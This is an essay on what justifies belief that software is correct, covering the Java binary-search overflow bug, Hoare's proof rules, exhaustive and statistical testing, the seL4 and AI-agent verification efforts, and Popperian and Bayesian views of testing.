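# Knowing that software is correct: proof, testing and code that no person understands

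## What it means to know that a program is correct

A computer program, a set of instructions that a machine carries out, is correct if it does what it should on every input it may receive. Since the 1960s computer scientists, and later philosophers, have disagreed about what justifies believing that a program is correct. Some ask for a proof, while others trust a long record of runs without a failure or the judgement of a person who has read and understood the code. The question has become more pressing because AI systems now write so many programs, tests and even proofs that nobody reads them, and the people who run these programs have to decide what evidence to accept.

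### Correct according to what

We can judge a program correct only against a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013) follows Raymond Turner, who holds that a statement becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". This means that if the program doesn't match the statement, the program has to change. The entry's example is a phone app for blocking call centres. Its specification may require the app to keep a list of known numbers, renew the list every few days and refuse any call from a number on it. An app that does all this is correct, even if a call centre gets through with a new number. The users wanted an end to nuisance calls, and the specification is only somebody's attempt to describe what they wanted.

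Wayne concludes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that people prove only that a program conforms to its specification, never that it is correct as such. For example, he wrote a function that returns the element before x in a list, or the last element if x comes first, and a specification for it. Given the list a, r, x, r, the function correctly returns r. The specification rejects this answer because it requires x to come first whenever the result equals the last element, which here is also r. Wayne noticed this only while checking his article for errors.

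*(Programs), Proofs and Refutations (and Tests and Mutants)* (Groce, 2024) presents a dialogue in which a student objects that a proof merely shifts trust from the program to the specification. A classmate answers that the specification may be much simpler than the program. For a small search routine the gain is slight, and for an operating system the specification would itself be a huge document. Groce thinks the problem may grow as language models write more programs.

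A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is a run in which the program does the wrong thing. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if no input reaches it. A test is a run on a chosen input with a check of the output. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right, such as a table of known answers, a second program or a person looking at a screen. A proof is an argument, in which each step follows from the ones before, that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers.

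Proofs and tests support belief in different ways. A proof works by deduction, in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Testing usually works by induction, which passes from cases someone has observed to cases nobody has. A thousand good runs may make the next good run likely, but they don't guarantee it. (Mathematical induction, the standard method for proving things about loops, is a form of deduction in spite of its name.)

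### A proved program with a fault in it

Binary search finds a value, the key, in a list sorted in ascending order. It compares the key with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. Searching a million elements takes about twenty comparisons. The specification is short. Given a sorted array `a` of n elements, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the program must return a position that holds the key or report that the key is absent.

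```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high
    mid = (low + high) / 2     # whole-number division
    if a[mid] == key
        return mid
    if a[mid] < key
        low = mid + 1
    else
        high = mid - 1
return NOT_FOUND
```

To reason about a loop, programmers look for an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass leaves true. Hoare's logic formalized this method. For this version, Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, gives an invariant whose two main parts are that every element to the left of `low` is smaller than the key and every element to the right of `high` is larger. So if the key is in the array, it lies between the two bounds. At the start no elements lie outside the bounds, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the beginning of a pass and the middle element is smaller than the key. Because the array is in order, everything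 before the middle is smaller too, so moving `low` to `mid + 1` keeps the invariant true. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the middle element is larger.

The loop must also stop. Since `mid` lies between `low` and `high`, each pass removes at least one element from the range, and if the range becomes empty, the key is not in the array. This is easy to get wrong. Bertrand Meyer opens a series of articles for Communications of the ACM with an attempt at binary search that moves the lower bound to the midpoint instead of past it. When two elements are left, the midpoint is the lower bound, so the loop can run for ever.

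The program above has no such error, and small tests support the argument. In the array 2, 5, 7, 11, 13, a search for 11 reads positions 2 and 3 and returns 3. A search for 6 reads positions 2, 0 and 1 and reports that the key is absent. Empty and one-element arrays also work. Small cases are good at exposing common errors. One of Groce's students points out that if the loop condition used `<` instead of `<=`, a search of a one-element array would miss its only element. The students propose a plain scan from left to right as an oracle. If the array contains duplicates, the two methods can return different positions and both be right, so the oracle also has to check the value at the returned position.

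The fault is in the line that computes `mid`. In Java an ordinary integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, so a larger sum of `low` and `high` wraps round to a negative number. The argument relied on `mid` lying between `low` and `high`, which is always true for mathematical integers but fails in Java when the sum overflows.

The bug database of OpenJDK (2004), the project that maintains Java's open-source code, contains a user's report of 11 May 2004. The user had built an array of 1.1 billion bytes, all zero except the last, which was 1, and ran a binary search for the 1. The search should have returned 1,099,999,999, but the program stopped with an error after trying to read position −1,064,671,149. Five passes each discard the left half of what remains, so `low` climbs to 1,065,625,000 while `high` stays at 1,099,999,999. Their sum is 2,165,624,999, about 18 million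 more than a Java `int` can hold, so it wraps round to −2,129,342,297. Half of that, rounded down, is the position in the error message.

The search can fail only if the array has more than 2³⁰ elements, about 1.07 billion, and even then most searches succeed. In an array as long as the one in that report, the bad sum occurs only when the key is in the last 1/32 of the positions.

In *Programming pearls*, a column on writing correct programs, Jon Bentley (1983) argued that research on verification had given programmers "a fundamental understanding" of their work. He had asked professional programmers in courses at IBM and Bell Labs to write a binary search, and according to Dasdan about 90 per cent still had bugs in their programs after thirty minutes of testing and fixing. Bentley reasoned from invariants, proved his own version correct and then tested it. Joshua Bloch (2006) reported in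 *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's version had the midpoint fault, as did the one Bloch had written for the Java library, where the fault had gone unnoticed for about nine years. Bentley explains that the faulty line sets m to the average of the two bounds, rounded down. Readers found nothing wrong with that for two decades, and lecture notes from Monmouth University derive the same line from the same kind of invariant.

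One repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never exceeds `high`. The repair Bloch first proposed for C was itself faulty, because it relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader wrote to him.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct isn't enough and that one must test it too. But Bentley had tested his, and an array of a billion elements was too large to test in the 1980s and is still awkward now. The Java developers added a test for this fault, *Big.java*, but Buchholz (2006) explains in a comment there that a proper test needs too much memory. By default, the file uses arrays of 1,071 elements, on which the old code would also have passed.

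A more careful proof can catch the overflow. Dasdan wrote the search in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each program meets its specification. The verifier rejects the old midpoint calculation once the program requires `low + high` to fit into 32 bits. Somebody has to think of adding that requirement, because Dafny's own integers have no upper limit. This difference between the integers in a proof and those in a machine causes problems well beyond this example.

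Whether the program is correct depends on its specification and its language. In Java, it is incorrect if the specification covers every array the language allows, but correct if the specification limits arrays to 2³⁰ elements. In Python, where integers grow as needed, the midpoint calculation is harmless at any size, and Dasdan found it still in use in Python's standard library. *A survey of binary search* mentions many discussions of whether the fault lies in the algorithm or the integer type, which nobody can settle without first choosing a specification and a language.

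### When testing is proof

A correct program must be right on every possible input, even though it will receive only a tiny part of them in its lifetime. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, defended this requirement with the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Nobody knows in advance which multiplications users will ask for, and programmers can write "the product" without worrying about which numbers are involved only if every product is right. But there are 2⁵⁴ pairs of factors, and Dijkstra calculated in *On the reliability of programs* that trying each pair once, at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, would take 30,000 years. From this he concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

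"Never" is too strong, as Wayne points out. Suppose the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, the program always gives the same output for the same input, and the oracle is right. Then a complete set of passed tests is a proof by cases, as deductive as any other. How far this reaches is a matter of arithmetic. At a billion tests a second:

| Input | Number of cases | Time to try them all |
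|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 2³², about 4.3 billion | about 4 seconds |
| Two 27-bit numbers (Dijkstra's circuit) | 2⁵⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 7 months |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

Programmers do run such tests. In a comment in Oil Shell's *float test.cc*, a developer recommends trying every 32-bit floating-point number and says this took 12 minutes without parallel processing. Roughly two hundred machines running at the rate in the table would finish Dijkstra's own example in about a day. His argument still holds for the last row, which would take a billion machines around 10¹³ years.

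Reasoning can also cut the number of cases to test. In the method Wayne describes, the tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that a program that is right on one member of a class is right on all of them, and tests one member of each. The method suits binary search well, because the program uses the array's contents only to compare them with the key. In an ordered array, the elements smaller than the key come first, then those equal to it, then those larger, and any of these groups may be empty. An array of n elements therefore gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cases, whatever values it holds. For all lengths from 0 to 1,000 the total is 167,668,501 cases, which would take less than a fifth of a second at the table's rate. Passing those tests would complete a sound proof that the faulty program is correct for every ordered array of up to 1,000 elements, but the program would still crash on the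 array of 1.1 billion.

Model checking, an established verification technique, in effect tests a simplified version of the program exhaustively. Meyer explains in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* that if this finds no failure, the original program is safe. If it does find one, somebody must determine whether the original fails too or whether the simplification caused the failure.

### Two questions, four views

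It is common to speak as if proof meant understanding and testing meant doing without it. That runs two questions together. One is whether the evidence is deductive or statistical, that is, whether it settles every case or generalises from a sample. The other is whether any person follows it. All four combinations occur:

| | A person follows it | No person follows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Deductive** | The invariant argument for binary search, worked through on paper | A passed test on each of the 4.3 billion possible inputs of a function nobody has read |
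| **Statistical** | Dasdan's 9,566 tests of search programs whose working he explains line by line | Ten million random inputs without a failure, on AI-written code that nobody has opened |

Someone who has tested a function on all 4.3 billion inputs doesn't have to worry about an unlucky sample, but may still have no idea why the function works. Following an argument for correctness is no guarantee either, since many careful readers followed Bentley's and missed the bug. Some evidence combines human understanding with automated checking. In a later article for Communications of the ACM, Meyer presents a binary search that the verifier AutoProof proves correct from the program text, without running any tests. A person wrote the invariant and can explain it, while the tool works through the individual logical steps.

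There are four views of what justifies believing that a program is correct. The oldest is that only a proof is enough, because tests cover too few of the possible inputs. Defenders of testing answer that a program should be judged by how often it fails in actual use, which only running it can show. A third view is that someone has to understand how the program works in order to judge whether it does the right thing and to change it safely. The most recent is that people can rely on independent mechanical checks instead of reading the code, such as proof checkers and tests hidden from whatever wrote the program.

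## The case for proof

The oldest of the four views rests on the claim, made in Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), that a person can in principle work out everything a program will do in a given environment by reasoning from its text. Somebody has to measure the strength of a steel beam, because the drawing of a bridge doesn't show it. A program has no such hidden properties, provided that the language and the machine behave as described (a proviso that the philosopher James Fetzer later turned into an objection to the whole idea). If everything a program does follows from its text, then its correctness does too.

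Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces this approach to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969. Hoare credited Floyd with the essentials of the method, which Floyd had used on flowcharts and Hoare applied to program texts.

### One argument for every input

Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. This applies to anyone who treats a circuit or a program as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs, because whole classes of critical cases may go untried. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope is to open the box and use its structure. For a program, that means using its text, which determines all its runs, including those that nobody will ever try.

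Sampling works well enough for most other products. Dijkstra (1988) observed in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and the largest nails can trust it with the sizes in between, because its behaviour changes gradually. In a program, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, so two good results are weak evidence about the inputs between them. Size makes the problem worse, because if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. For 1,000 components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, that probability is about 37 per cent.

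Dijkstra illustrated the alternative with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of an 8 by 8 board that is missing two opposite corners. Colouring the squares like a chessboard gives the answer much faster than going through all the arrangements. Every domino covers one white square and one black one, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement works. The same short argument covers the infinitely many rectangular boards with sides of even length. Dijkstra wanted programmers to treat the possible runs of a program in the same way, by reasoning about the text that defines them rather than about individual runs.

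### Hoare's rules

Such reasoning needs rules for what each kind of instruction does. Hoare stated his as triples, which textbooks now write like this:

```
{P} S {Q}
```

S is a piece of code, and P and Q are statements about the values of its variables. The triple means that if the precondition P is true before S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. Four rules are enough for a small language.

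- **Assignment.** The instruction `x := f` gives the variable x the value of the expression f. For Q to be true afterwards, Q with f in place of x must be true before. If r < 10 is to hold after `r := r - 5`, then r − 5 < 10 must hold before it.
- **Sequence.** From {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} one may conclude {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.
- **Consequence.** One may replace the precondition by any statement that implies it, and the postcondition by any statement that it implies.
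- **While.** From {I and B} S {I} one may conclude {I} while B do S {I and not B}.

In the rule for while loops, I is the loop invariant, which the argument for binary search also used. The rule does not depend on the number of passes, so one check of the loop body covers them all, whether the loop runs twice or two billion times.

### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example divides x by y, both non-negative integers, by subtracting y until what is left is smaller than y.

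```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y <= r do
    r := r - y;
    q := 1 + q
```

Dividing 17 by 5 takes r through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q counts 0, 1, 2, 3. The quotient is 3 and the remainder 2. At every stage r + 5 × q equals 17, which suggests the invariant x = r + y × q. Hoare's proof has twelve lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = x + y × 0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = x + y × 0} r := x {x = r + y × 0} | assignment |
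| 3 | {x = r + y × 0} q := 0 {x = r + y × q} | assignment |
| 4 | {true} r := x {x = r + y × 0} | consequence, from 1 and 2 |
| 5 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y × q} | sequence, from 4 and 3 |
| 6 | If x = r + y × q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q) | arithmetic |
| 7 | {x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q)} r := r − y {x = r + y × (1 + q)} | assignment |
| 8 | {x = r + y × (1 + q)} q := 1 + q {x = r + y × q} | assignment |
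| 9 | {x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q)} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {x = r + y × q} | sequence, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | {x = r + y × q and y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {x = r + y × q} | consequence, from 6 and 9 |
| 11 | {x = r + y × q} the whole loop {x = r + y × q and r < y} | while, from 10 |
| 12 | {true} the whole program {x = r + y × q and r < y} | sequence, from 5 and 11 |

Only lines 1 and 6 involve reasoning about numbers. Line 6 moves one y from the remainder to the product, which requires y ≤ r because the variables cannot be negative.

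Hoare pointed out that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops. If y is 0, the condition 0 ≤ r stays true because subtracting 0 doesn't change r, so the program runs for ever. Line 12 is still true, because a triple concerns only runs that finish. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, calls it a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and notes that code that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

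To prove that the program stops, we add the precondition y > 0 and show that the remainder r is a non-negative integer that falls with every pass. The loop body runs only when y ≤ r, so r − y is never negative, and since y is at least 1, each pass lowers r by at least 1. Because r starts at x, the loop ends after at most x passes. Together with line 12, this shows that the program finds the right quotient and remainder for every x and every positive y.

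It may still take too long. Dividing the largest 64-bit number by 1 takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 passes, which would last for centuries even at a billion a second. Lampson remarks that "eventually" isn't a very useful guarantee when people want a result within two seconds. Dijkstra proved a faster program correct. It doubles the divisor until it exceeds the dividend, then repeatedly halves it, subtracting it wherever it fits. For the same two numbers this takes 64 doublings and 64 halvings, but the doubled divisor reaches 2⁶⁴, one more than a 64-bit integer can hold. Dijkstra had stated that his proof relied on exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to twice the dividend.

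Hoare chose axioms that allow for overflow. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he wanted them strong enough for programmers to write correct programs and weak enough to suit very different machines. His nine axioms of arithmetic, such as x + y = y + x, hold for the infinite set of non-negative integers. They also hold on machines with a largest number, whether an overflowing sum stops the program, stays at the maximum or wraps round to start again from zero. Every step of the division proof is therefore valid on all these machines.

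Binary search needs the midpoint to lie between the two bounds, and this doesn't follow from the nine axioms. On a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and whose sums wrap round, 2 + 2 is 0, so if both bounds are 2, the midpoint is 0. All nine axioms are true on that machine, so they can't be enough to prove that the midpoint lies between the bounds. Hoare expected the axioms to be insufficient wherever a program depends on a particular kind of machine, and he counted this among the benefits of formal proof. Bentley's proof was informal, so it could assume ordinary arithmetic without anyone noticing.

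### Program and proof together

Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, advised against writing a program first and proving it afterwards, because the proof then only adds to the programmer's work. He argued that program and proof should "grow hand in hand". For example, a program that divides x by y must find a quotient q and a remainder r such that x = r + y × q and r < y. The equation is easy to satisfy by itself, by setting r to x and q to 0, so we make it the invariant and loop until r < y. Each pass must reduce r, so we subtract y from it. This makes the right-hand side of the equation too small by y, so we add 1 to q to restore the equality. These steps give us the whole program and a reason for each line.

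Dijkstra wanted programmers to state an invariant for every loop they wrote and prove that the loop ends. He also wanted them to write only "intellectually manageable programs", since a person's capacity to follow an argument is small and fixed. Abstraction would keep large programs manageable. Once programmers have proved what a subroutine does, they can use it without thinking about how it works, as mathematicians use a theorem without going through its proof again. Hoare added that they can then replace the subroutine with any other that meets the same specification.

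Whether this works for very large programs depends on how fast the effort grows. Dijkstra assumed that the effort of understanding a program need not grow faster than its length, and said only that experience had not yet refuted this. He also predicted, wrongly, that before the end of the 1970s programmers would build the most demanding systems of the day almost without bugs, at a few per cent of the labour they then required.

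By 1988 Dijkstra was proposing an introductory course in which students would prove every program correct and run none. The university would ensure that no computer on campus could execute the course's programming language. Communications of the ACM printed the talk with critiques by his colleagues, under the title *Teaching Computing Science*. One can accept the case for proof and still let students run their programs. A student who runs the division program with y = 0 will discover within seconds that a precondition is missing.

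### Letting a machine check the steps

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In 1972 Dijkstra saw no way for a machine to enforce his rule about invariants, because that seemed to require an automatic theorem prover and he could not show that one was possible. But Hoare had noted that one can tell whether a text fits the assignment rule just by comparing symbols. Checking line 7 of the division proof means copying the postcondition, replacing every r with r − y, and comparing the result with the precondition. A short program can do this for all twelve lines. That spares people the tedium that Hoare admitted and that made Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubt that people would ever read such proofs.

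A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. In Isabelle, a widely used one, the user writes commands that each name a known fact or a strategy to try. A strategy may search through thousands of possibilities, and it may contain faults. But only the kernel, a small part of the program, can add a statement to the proved theorems, and only if the statement is an axiom or follows from earlier theorems by one of a few basic rules. A faulty strategy can therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a false statement a theorem unless the kernel is also faulty.

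For programs, the usual method begins by removing the instructions. Once somebody has supplied the precondition, the invariant and the postcondition, software can apply Hoare's rules backwards and produce plain logical formulas, which practitioners call proof obligations. The division program gives four:

- x = x + y × 0, so the invariant is true at the start.
- If x = r + y × q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q), so each pass keeps it true.
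- If x = r + y × q and y ≤ r is false, then x = r + y × q and r < y, so the result is right when the loop ends.
- If y > 0 and y ≤ r, then 0 ≤ r − y < r, so the loop does end.

Verifiers pass such formulas to SMT solvers, programs that can settle many questions about numbers and arrays automatically. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal analysis, and proved properties of it with the verifier GNATprove. The solvers settled all but a few of the 49,280 obligations. They gave no hint of how to prove the rest, which included one about the positions of bytes in an encryption scheme. The agents then proved these in Isabelle, where the kernel checks each step. When an SMT solver reports success, the user normally has to trust the solver itself, which is a far larger program than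 a kernel.

### No method for every program

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. If such a program existed, we could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program, determines whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and then loops forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is impossible.

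By Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This rules out a general test for correctness. For example, a method that could always tell whether a program divides correctly would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether some program A stops on input i, we could write a new program that first runs A on i and then runs a correct division routine. The new program would divide correctly exactly when A stops on i.

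Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, argue that verification would have no general solution even if somebody could solve the halting problem. Nearly all useful software does arithmetic, so its specification includes axioms of arithmetic. A model of these axioms is any structure in which they are all true. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic, the axioms have infinitely many structurally different models, including some with "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Symons and Horner require a verifier to show that every model of the specification corresponds to some model of the program. Each check takes at least some minimum time, so the verifier would never finish.

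A reviewer objected that people who specify arithmetic don't usually mean these strange models. Symons and Horner replied that they know of no reason in principle why a specification must exclude them. Even if they are right, their argument assumes that a verifier has to take the models one by one. Hoare's twelve-line proof covers every model of his nine axioms at once, just as the colouring argument covers all the boards. These axioms already have infinitely many models, because they are true of wrap-round arithmetic with a largest number of any size.

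Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to a method that must work for every program. Programmers only have to prove their own programs correct, and they can write ones they know how to prove. Consider a loop that takes a positive integer, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and repeats until it reaches 1. Mathematicians tried for decades without success to prove that this loop always stops. A programmer who follows Dijkstra's rule would not write it in that form. Adding a counter that ends the loop after a million passes makes termination trivial to prove, though the specification must then allow the program to stop before reaching 1. Symons and Horner concede that probably nobody who works on verification pursues the goal they show to be impossible.

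This reply helps the author of a new program more than someone who inherits a million lines of code with no stated invariants. In *Correct by construction*, van Emden (2018) gives the difficulty of verifying existing code as a reason to derive programs that are correct from the start. The theorems also imply that every automatic verifier will either accept some incorrect programs or fail on some correct ones. An open obligation therefore doesn't prove that the program is wrong. The agents in Philipp's project had to determine whether each one came from a real bug, a missing or weak annotation, or a limit of the prover.

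### What a proof costs

Symons and Horner also list practical complaints about Hoare's method, including that finding the proofs took inspiration and that nobody knew how to automate it. Hoare and Dijkstra knew that proof was laborious. Hoare expected it to be difficult "even for programmers of high caliber", but thought it would eventually be worth the effort because testing often took more than half of a project's time. Dijkstra needed about two pages to prove a two-line search loop correct and wrote that the proof's "pomp and length" infuriated him. He suggested proving such common patterns once, as theorems, and citing them afterwards.

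The seL4 microkernel is the usual measure of how much work a full proof takes. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof, done in Isabelle, that seL4's C code meets its specification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into proving seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Counting only those 11, the team proved about 800 lines per person-year.

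Philipp's collection is almost nine times as large, at 77,700 lines, and AI agents wrote nearly all of it. A human supervisor gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote no proofs. Philipp estimates that this kind of assurance now costs 20 to 40 times less than it did by hand. The estimate depends on one comparison. A junior developer had taken about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging encryption keys, and prove it free of run-time errors. With the agents, a comparable result took about six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40. Philipp halves that factor to allow for review and for preparing the agents' instructions, and calls the comparison "illustrative only". The comparison includes only hours of human work, not the fees for the AI models, which came to about 150 euros for FrodoKEM and two other modules.

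The comparison also concerns a much weaker property than the one Klein and colleagues proved. A program free of run-time errors never overflows, never reads outside an array and never uses a variable before it has a value, but it may still compute the wrong thing, as the agents' first FrodoKEM did for some settings. The agents did prove that their hash functions, the AES cipher and the key-exchange function X25519 compute what their specifications require. Philipp chose these because their mathematics is simple enough to model, and he reports no hours of manual work for comparison. The study is therefore some evidence that ruling out run-time errors now takes much less work than it did, but it does not measure how much work a proof like seL4's would take today.

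## The case for testing

A proof can show that a program never does the wrong thing, but people who depend on a program often only want to know how frequently it will fail when they use it. Defenders of testing think this failure rate has to be measured, like the strength of a steel beam. They can agree with Hoare that a program's text determines what it does on every input. But how often it fails also depends on which inputs people give it, and the text doesn't contain that information.

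### The operational profile

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) describes how people use a program with an operational profile, which gives each possible input t its probability Q(t) of occurring in use. The failure rate θ is the sum of Q(t) over all the inputs on which the program fails, so it is the probability that the next use fails. The probability of N uses without a failure is (1 − θ)ᴺ. If θ is 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 uses and 37 per cent for 1,000.

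The same program can have very different failure rates for different users. The binary search with the midpoint fault has a failure rate of 0 for someone who searches only short arrays. For someone who searches an array of 1.1 billion elements, with the key equally likely to be anywhere in it, θ is 1/32. A binary search with `<` in place of `<=` misses 512 of the elements in an array of 1,023, because its loop stops before checking the last remaining candidate. One of Groce's students suspects that such failures might be rare in a big array. The array's size doesn't make them rare, but the student is right that much depends on what people look for. If only one search in a million is for an element that is present, about one search in two million fails, and it may be years before anyone notices.

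θ is also better defined than the number of faults. Suppose a programmer repairs the binary search by changing the midpoint formula. The fault then seems to lie in the formula. Declaring the variables as 64-bit integers removes the same failures, and then the fault seems to lie in the declarations. Frankl and colleagues point out that two teams debugging the same program may therefore count different faults. Whether the program fails on a given input depends only on the program and its specification.

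### What follows from a run of passed tests

Suppose we draw n inputs independently from the operational profile and the program passes on all of them. A program with failure rate θ passes one such test with probability 1 − θ, and all n with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. If we want this to be at most 5 per cent, we need

```
(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ) ≈ 3 / θ
```

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small θ, ln(1 − θ) is about −θ. The exact numbers of tests are:

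| Failure rate to rule out | Passed tests for 95 per cent confidence | Passed tests for 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The 95 per cent means that a program with a failure rate of 0.001 or more would pass all 2,995 tests at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that θ is below 0.001.

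The best argument for testing is that the formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs. Dijkstra's multiplication circuit has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, but if 2,995 multiplications drawn at random all give the right answer, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand goes wrong. Dijkstra could reply that if all pairs of factors are equally likely, the circuit may still be wrong for 18 trillion of them. The number of tests needed also grows as θ shrinks, which makes the method impractical for systems that must almost never fail.

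### What the bound assumes

The calculation requires independent draws. We learn little more from two thousand nearly identical searches than from one. Many programs also store data between uses, so whether they fail on one input may depend on earlier ones. Frankl and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole session, begun from a fixed state, as a single input. We then need 2,995 sessions, which may take far longer than 2,995 mouse clicks. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, conventional statistics is suspect for program tests because its assumptions about independence and distribution do not hold. This objection is serious when the sample is a collection of hand-picked tests, but weaker when the inputs are drawn at random, because the tester draws them independently.

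The tester must also draw inputs from the right profile. Frankl and colleagues consider an exact profile far too detailed to obtain in many applications, and even a rough one takes considerable effort. The effect of a wrong profile depends on the kind of error. If no input is more than twice as likely in use as in the tests, the true failure rate is at most twice the rate under the test profile, so the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.002. But if the tests leave out some kind of input, such as very long arrays, they give no bound on how often such inputs cause failures.

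A third requirement is an oracle that detects every failure. If it detects each failure with probability one half, 2,995 passed tests again give a bound of only 0.002. A crash is easy to detect, but a slightly wrong tax calculation may look correct.

Finally, the code must stay the same. If a programmer repairs something after the 2,000th test, the first 2,000 results belong to a different program, and strictly speaking the count starts again. The models of Frankl and colleagues assume that every repair removes some failures and adds none. This isn't always true, as Bloch's faulty repair of binary search shows.

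### The Bayesian version

To get a probability that the program is reliable, we need a prior, which is a probability distribution for θ before any tests. The simplest prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next run succeeds is then

```
(n + 1) / (n + 2)
```

We can derive this without calculus. Imagine random points on a line from 0 to 1. One is θ, and each of the others stands for a run, which succeeds if its point lies above θ. The first n runs all succeed if θ is the lowest of n + 1 points, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The first n + 1 runs all succeed with probability 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the formula.

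After 2,995 successes, the probability that the next run succeeds is 2,996/2,997, or about 99.97 per cent. The probability that θ is below 0.001 is about 95 per cent, so the common misreading of the confidence bound is correct in this case. But the probability that the next 2,995 runs all succeed is only 2,996/5,991, or about one half.

With this prior, no number of passed tests can raise the probability that the program is completely correct above zero, because the prior gives the single value θ = 0 zero probability. Suppose instead that we give complete correctness a probability of 1 per cent in advance and spread the other 99 per cent evenly over all failure rates. After 2,995 passed tests, the probability of correctness is about 97 per cent. But if we keep the 1 per cent and believe that an incorrect program of this kind fails about once in a million uses, the same tests leave the probability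 at about 1 per cent, because an incorrect program would almost certainly have passed them too. Our conclusion about correctness therefore depends heavily on how often we think faulty programs fail.

Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, proposed a theory of how many tests guarantee correctness with a given probability, and claimed that the theory needs no prior assumptions about failures. The Bayesian calculation can't give that number without a prior. A failure rate is easier to establish, because a confidence bound on it needs no prior.

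### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper would have rejected the Bayesian calculation whatever the prior. He held that no number of observations justifies belief in a universal claim, and that scientists make progress by trying to refute their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dijkstra's remark about testing as the same principle applied to programs. A test is an attempt to refute the hypothesis that the program is correct, and a passed test is a failed attempt. In an essay on Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Groce concludes that no number of correct runs should convince us that a program does what it is supposed to. Popper's "idol of certainty" explicitly included degrees of probability, so he would not have accepted even the claim that the next run will succeed with a probability of 99.97 per cent.

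Bergstra (2012), in *About Instruction Sequence Testing*, finds Dijkstra's remark hard to defend if testing is a kind of measurement. Measurements lead to probabilities, and the probabilities that a fault is present and that it is absent add up to 1, so evidence about one is always evidence about the other. The remark makes sense only if we demand certainty, but then a failed test doesn't prove that the program has a fault either, because another part of the system may have caused the failure.

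Popper's theory of probability allows θ to be measured. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Popper, Karl*, he regarded probabilities as objective properties of experimental set-ups. The failure rate of a given program under a given profile is such a property. "This program fails less than once in a thousand uses" is therefore a hypothesis about the world, and running 2,995 random tests is a severe attempt to refute it. If the true rate were 0.01, the chance of passing them all would be less than one in ten trillion. A follower of Popper can accept this reasoning without saying how probable the hypothesis is.

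Groce extends Popper's approach to the tests themselves. In mutation testing, a tool makes small random changes to a program and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. If the tests pass on a mutant that behaves differently from the original, there may be a gap in the tests or the specification, or the original program may be wrong. For example, if a mutant of Java's repaired binary search restored the old midpoint formula, the developers' own test would not detect the change by default.

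### Looking for faults and measuring reliability

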